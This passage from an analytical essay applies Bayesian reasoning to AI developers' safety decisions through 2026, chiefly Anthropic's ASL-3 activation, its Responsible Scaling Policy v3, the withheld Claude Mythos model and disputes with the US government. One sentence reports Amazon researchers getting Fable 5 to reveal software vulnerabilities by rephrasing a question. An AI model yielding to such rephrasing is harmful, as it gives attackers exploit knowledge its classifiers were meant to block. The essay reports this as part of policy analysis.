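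Bayes' rule gives the new shares. The outsider multiplies each starting share by the chance of activation and divides by the total, which is 0.705:

- no-cost: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060, or 9% of the total
- small-cost: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.360, or 51%
- large-cost: 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, or 40%

The same method works for other decisions. The last row of the table applies it to an expensive action that the three kinds of company would take with probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8.

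| What the outsider sees | No-cost | Small-cost | Large-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The company activates the tier | 9% | 51% | 40% |
| The company declines to activate it | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| The company performs an expensive act instead | 4% | 24% | 72% |

Activation nearly rules out the no-cost company. It raises the large-cost share from 30% to 40%, but only because the no-cost share shrinks, and the small-cost and large-cost companies remain almost as hard to tell apart as before. Declining to activate in 2025 would have been much stronger evidence against a company than activating was in its favor.

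Each additional low-cost activation adds only a little evidence about whether a company would bear large costs. With these numbers, it would take about 26 independent low-cost activations to provide as much evidence as a single high-cost act. Anthropic's extension of ASL-3 to later models wasn't independent of the first activation, because the company had already built most of what it needed.

### Acting without proof

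The 0.9 for the small-cost company is the guess that matters most here. If such a company would often have found a way to avoid activation, 0.9 is too high. At 0.5, the large-cost share after activation rises to 52%.

There is a case for lowering it, because both companies had excuses not to activate the higher tier. Anthropic could have relied on Opus 4's narrow pass in the planning trial, and OpenAI could have relied on the similarity between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3, which it had rated below High.

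Companies will probably have to make bigger decisions on similarly unclear evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic called its continuing uncertainty about biological risk a "zone of ambiguity", which longer studies do little to resolve because stronger models come out before the studies finish. A company that waits for proof may never act. A company's willingness to act without proof therefore has some value, even if it has only done so when the costs were low.

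Early activation can also make later precautions more likely without revealing anything about a company's motives. When Anthropic released the much stronger Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended classifiers it had been running for some time. A company with working classifiers and staff who know how to handle exemptions has less to give up at the next step than one that has neither.

Anthropic also counts its influence on rivals among its policy's successes. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since added classifiers like the ones it uses for ASL-3. If every developer adopts a safeguard, none of them loses customers to a rival that skips it, and the cost of the next safeguard becomes easier to bear.

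However, wide adoption of these safeguards weakens the inference about character, even though it does more good. xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a safety evaluation, yet described filters for biological requests a few weeks later. If companies with little interest in safety now routinely add such filters, the 0.2 probability of activation for the no-cost company is too low. At 0.6, the no-cost share after activation would be 22% instead of 9%.

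### Tests the companies could adjust

The companies helped to set the requirements they had to meet. Anthropic read its deployment standard as excluding disproportionate costs and narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch. OpenAI's framework leaves the company to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. Neither fact shows bad faith, and any standard needs interpreting. But if a company can lower a cost until it is bearable, accepting that cost shows little about whether it would accept one it couldn't lower.

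By the last weeks before each launch, the companies had already paid for most of the safeguards. Anthropic's earlier decision to start building them before it knew whether it would need them is better evidence of willingness to bear costs, but it involved tens of millions of dollars rather than billions.

OpenAI's decisions are even harder to interpret. It postponed gpt-oss by up to 22 days, but it gives that model away, so it probably lost little revenue. The monitoring it added to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 may be better evidence that it will bear larger costs, but without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the cost was closer to 1% or 20%.

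### How Anthropic described the cost afterwards

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic said of the first activation that it had been able to implement ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is the company's most direct statement about the cost, and it agrees with the estimates based on Anthropic's accounts.

Anthropic then warned in the announcement that this might not remain true at higher levels, and gave the protection of model weights as an example. The research organisation RAND has described a security level, SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic concluded that some protections it had planned for later tiers might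 be impossible unless companies and governments acted together.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided against it because doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it split its old commitments into those it plans to carry out regardless of what its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. It will promote the recommendations but not carry them out alone.

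*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains how the new policy changed Anthropic's position on pausing. Anthropic had called the earlier policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, which implied that it would stop if it had to. The new policy drops that language. Anthropic also used to start with strong protections, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them, but it now starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

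The old commitment was never absolute, because it included an exception for less careful rivals. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause in practice, which is partly why the change worried them less than it worried others.

Version 3 didn't lower any protection already in place. Anthropic promised to maintain at least ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at comparable cost. These promises are useful, but outsiders will learn less from them than they would have from the old ones. Anthropic chose its firm commitments partly because it expects to be able to afford them, so keeping them will be weak evidence that it would accept larger costs.

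Version 3 partly answers the question that the 2025 activation left open. With it, Anthropic was saying that its willingness to bear at least some of the largest costs depends on what others do. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic is unwilling to bear large costs. A company could sincerely accept a huge loss to prevent a disaster and still see no point in stopping alone if it believed that a less careful rival would take its place.

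### Karnofsky on pausing

Holden Karnofsky, the adviser who described the confusion among staff about the security standard, led the rewriting and gave a blunter explanation in a personal post. He is not a detached observer, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic's day-to-day operations and is Dario Amodei's sister. He first pushed for the change in February 2025, three months before the company activated ASL-3. An influential member of staff was therefore already arguing against committing to the large cost when Anthropic accepted the small one.

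Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow its work. Karnofsky thought this would be extremely damaging to the company and do little visible good, and he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

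The 2025 decisions are a poor guide to how developers will act when safeguards are more burdensome. Anthropic could be cautious about Opus 4 because a false alarm would only use a modest amount of computing and inconvenience some biologists. When a false alarm might delay development by a year, the same doubts become a reason not to activate the safeguards. Anthropic may therefore become less willing to say "we can't rule it out" as the consequences of saying it grow. The gpt-oss decision fits this pattern, since a High rating would probably have blocked the release.

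Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier developer will pause or significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He expects that a company that stopped without strong evidence of danger would look alarmist and lose influence, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He prefers to reduce risk as much as possible for a given amount of harm to the business. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, but he doesn't trust anyone to write them down reliably in advance.

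Critics replied that a commitment is valuable because it holds when it becomes inconvenient. One said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that this impression had benefited Anthropic, for instance by making it easier for people worried about AI to work there. An Anthropic employee partly agreed, saying that some earlier statements about how firm the policy was showed poor judgement and deserved criticism. Other critics objected to Anthropic treating political reluctance as fixed. They argued that its chief executive had helped make a pause less likely by publicly dismissing the idea for years.

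Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, but they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the release would provoke the same reaction as a pause. They still prefer the new policy because it is more honest. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the exception to it, the company would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even when it wasn't.

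The critics have the stronger argument about trust, because people relied on a promise that turned out to be much weaker than it sounded. But their complaint supports Karnofsky's prediction about what companies will do. Several of them had expected the commitment to fail under competitive pressure, and one promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

### Withholding Claude Mythos

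Six weeks after releasing version 3, Anthropic did something much closer to the expensive act in the example. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that the company didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers learned to find them.

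The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from the policy and that it judged the catastrophic risks to be low. The company's most expensive public precaution was therefore more voluntary than activating ASL-3 had been. This reflects well on Anthropic's leadership, but it is discouraging about safety frameworks because the framework had no role in the decision.

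Anthropic says withholding Mythos cost it heavily. Dario and Daniela Amodei discussed the decision on Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, in an episode that *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) dates to June 10. Asked whether it was just good marketing, one of them answered that "we have suffered enormously commercially from not releasing this model". Cockatoo's transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the summary published with the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), attributes the point to Dario Amodei. Neither the transcript nor the summary gives a figure.

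Anthropic released a comparable model to the public on June 9, so the restriction lasted 63 days. The company took in about $8 billion in that time, assuming its second-quarter revenue was spread evenly. If a general release in April would have raised sales by 10%, the restriction cost roughly $800 million in revenue, more than five times the middle estimate for a year of ASL-3. The loss would be $400 million at 5% and $1.6 billion at 20%.

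Several things suggest that the true loss was at the lower end, or below it.

- Anthropic was short of computing. Even in June, it planned to remove the new model from its subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity. It might not have been able to serve many more customers in April.
- The $100 million of free usage it offered to partners was worth far less than that in costs. Inference took about 15% of revenue in early 2026, so serving $100 million of usage at list prices might have cost around $15 million.
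- Mythos sped up research inside Anthropic, as the same interview answer pointed out. While most competitors couldn't use the model, Anthropic could.
- The announcement attracted enormous attention. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called the decision unusual but thought it "could pay off in the long run".

Nolan put Anthropic's value at about $380 billion in April, and the title of the Bloomberg programme in June gave it as $965 billion. Revenue was growing so fast that the restriction may have had nothing to do with the rise. Still, "suffered enormously" seems the wrong description for a company whose quarterly sales and estimated value both more than doubled.

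These benefits weaken the inference because they would also attract companies willing to bear only small costs or none. In the earlier example, an expensive act that small-cost companies rarely perform would raise the large-cost share from 40%, its level after activation, to 75%. If the restriction was instead attractive enough that a small-cost company would choose it with probability 0.6 and a no-cost company with probability 0.1, the share would rise only to 51%. Withholding Mythos is better evidence than activating ASL-3, but how much better depends on how much Anthropic actually lost.

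One of the Amodeis also said that Anthropic could be more careful because it was the commercial leader, and that such a decision is very hard for a company that isn't. The Amodeis recalled delaying the first release of Claude by a few months when Anthropic was much smaller, so the company has also been cautious without a lead. But if caution depends mainly on a lead, outsiders should expect less of it whenever the lead narrows, which is also when competition makes a race most dangerous.

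### The general release, and a shutdown by the government

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos-class models was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company went from judging existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so this wasn't a reversal. Fable 5, the public version, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for approved organisations.

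Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity as well as biology, and Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including justified blocks. That is far higher than the 0.05% of queries Anthropic measured in its trial five months earlier, although sessions contain many queries and the new classifiers cover more subjects. Anthropic also required 30 days of data retention for all business traffic on its strongest models, so that it could investigate attacks that span many requests. This requirement presumably caused the data retention problems that Mowshowitz linked to Anthropic's slower growth.

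An outsider could interpret a developer's decision to use broad blocks rather than delay a release as willingness to accept drawbacks for the sake of safety, or as a sign that it would not accept a delay for the same reason.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The order reportedly followed Amazon researchers' discovery that they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic called the flaws minor, said that rival models could produce the same information, and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order.

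The government lifted the controls 18 days later, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option to reimpose the restrictions.

The sales Anthropic lost to an order it opposed aren't evidence that it was willing to bear costs. But the episode showed that the government could take a leading model off the market within a day, and that the company survived this without obvious lasting damage to its sales. Revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter. This is slightly reassuring about the commercial risk of a short, voluntary withdrawal, although customers might be less forgiving if the company itself had chosen to withdraw the model.

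### Revenue given up over China and the Pentagon

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. According to the published summary of the extended Bloomberg interview, he said this was a significant fraction of the company's revenue at the time.

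The size of the claimed loss is plausible. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million, and Anthropic lost it in one year, it would equal 7–11% of its 2025 revenue. In dollars, that is two to three times the middle estimate for ASL-3. The lost profit was smaller, because Anthropic would have had to pay for the computing to serve those customers. Amodei also had a reason to choose a high figure, since he gave it while trying to persuade the Pentagon that Anthropic was a patriotic supplier.

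Anthropic's reasons for giving up Chinese customers differ from the reasons for a safety pause. Amodei presented the decision as a defence of America's lead in AI. It may also have protected Anthropic's own lead, because the company says it has found large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to train competing models on Claude's answers. A company could act for these reasons and still refuse to delay a dangerous model. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice sales for something its leaders care about, but weaker evidence that it would slow down development for safety.

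Anthropic risked more in its dispute with the Pentagon. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Amodei refused on February 26, 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. He wouldn't allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, uses he said the company's contracts had never included. The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to force the company to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

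The department carried out the second threat in a letter Anthropic received on March 4. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Roytburg reported that by mid-June the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. The Pentagon contract Anthropic won in 2025 was worth $200 million, according to the Bloomberg programme.

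The eventual cost may have been modest, but a company's willingness to bear costs depends on what it expects when it decides. Amodei refused while several severe threats could still have been carried out, and a company willing to bear only small costs would probably have found a compromise. His refusal is therefore one of the strongest signs that Anthropic will bear large costs for some purposes. However, he was defending a limit Anthropic already had, and keeping it didn't require the company to hold back a product or fall behind a competitor.

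### A higher threshold without a pause

By 2026 Anthropic held that the whole industry should face limits, and it would not commit in advance to stopping alone. In the Mythos system card, the company said it was alarming that the world seemed to be heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. In the June programme, one of the Amodeis called for compulsory testing and auditing of models before release.

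In November, Anthropic reached the point where its old policy would have been expensive. Version 3 had replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with a single one, met by a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used this definition for AI R&D-5, the highest research threshold in the old policy. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

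Karnofsky had explained in February that staff generally understood the old policy to require protecting the model weights from state-backed thieves once a model crossed AI R&D-5. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. At the same threshold, version 3.0 committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which the company describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

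Anthropic declared the threshold met while it was preparing to go public, an awkward time for such news. This supports Karnofsky's argument that people judge models more honestly when the answer doesn't force them to stop. But the policy change removed the clearest test of the company's willingness to bear a large cost. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause, use its exception for less careful rivals, or rewrite the rule under pressure, and outsiders would have seen which it chose.
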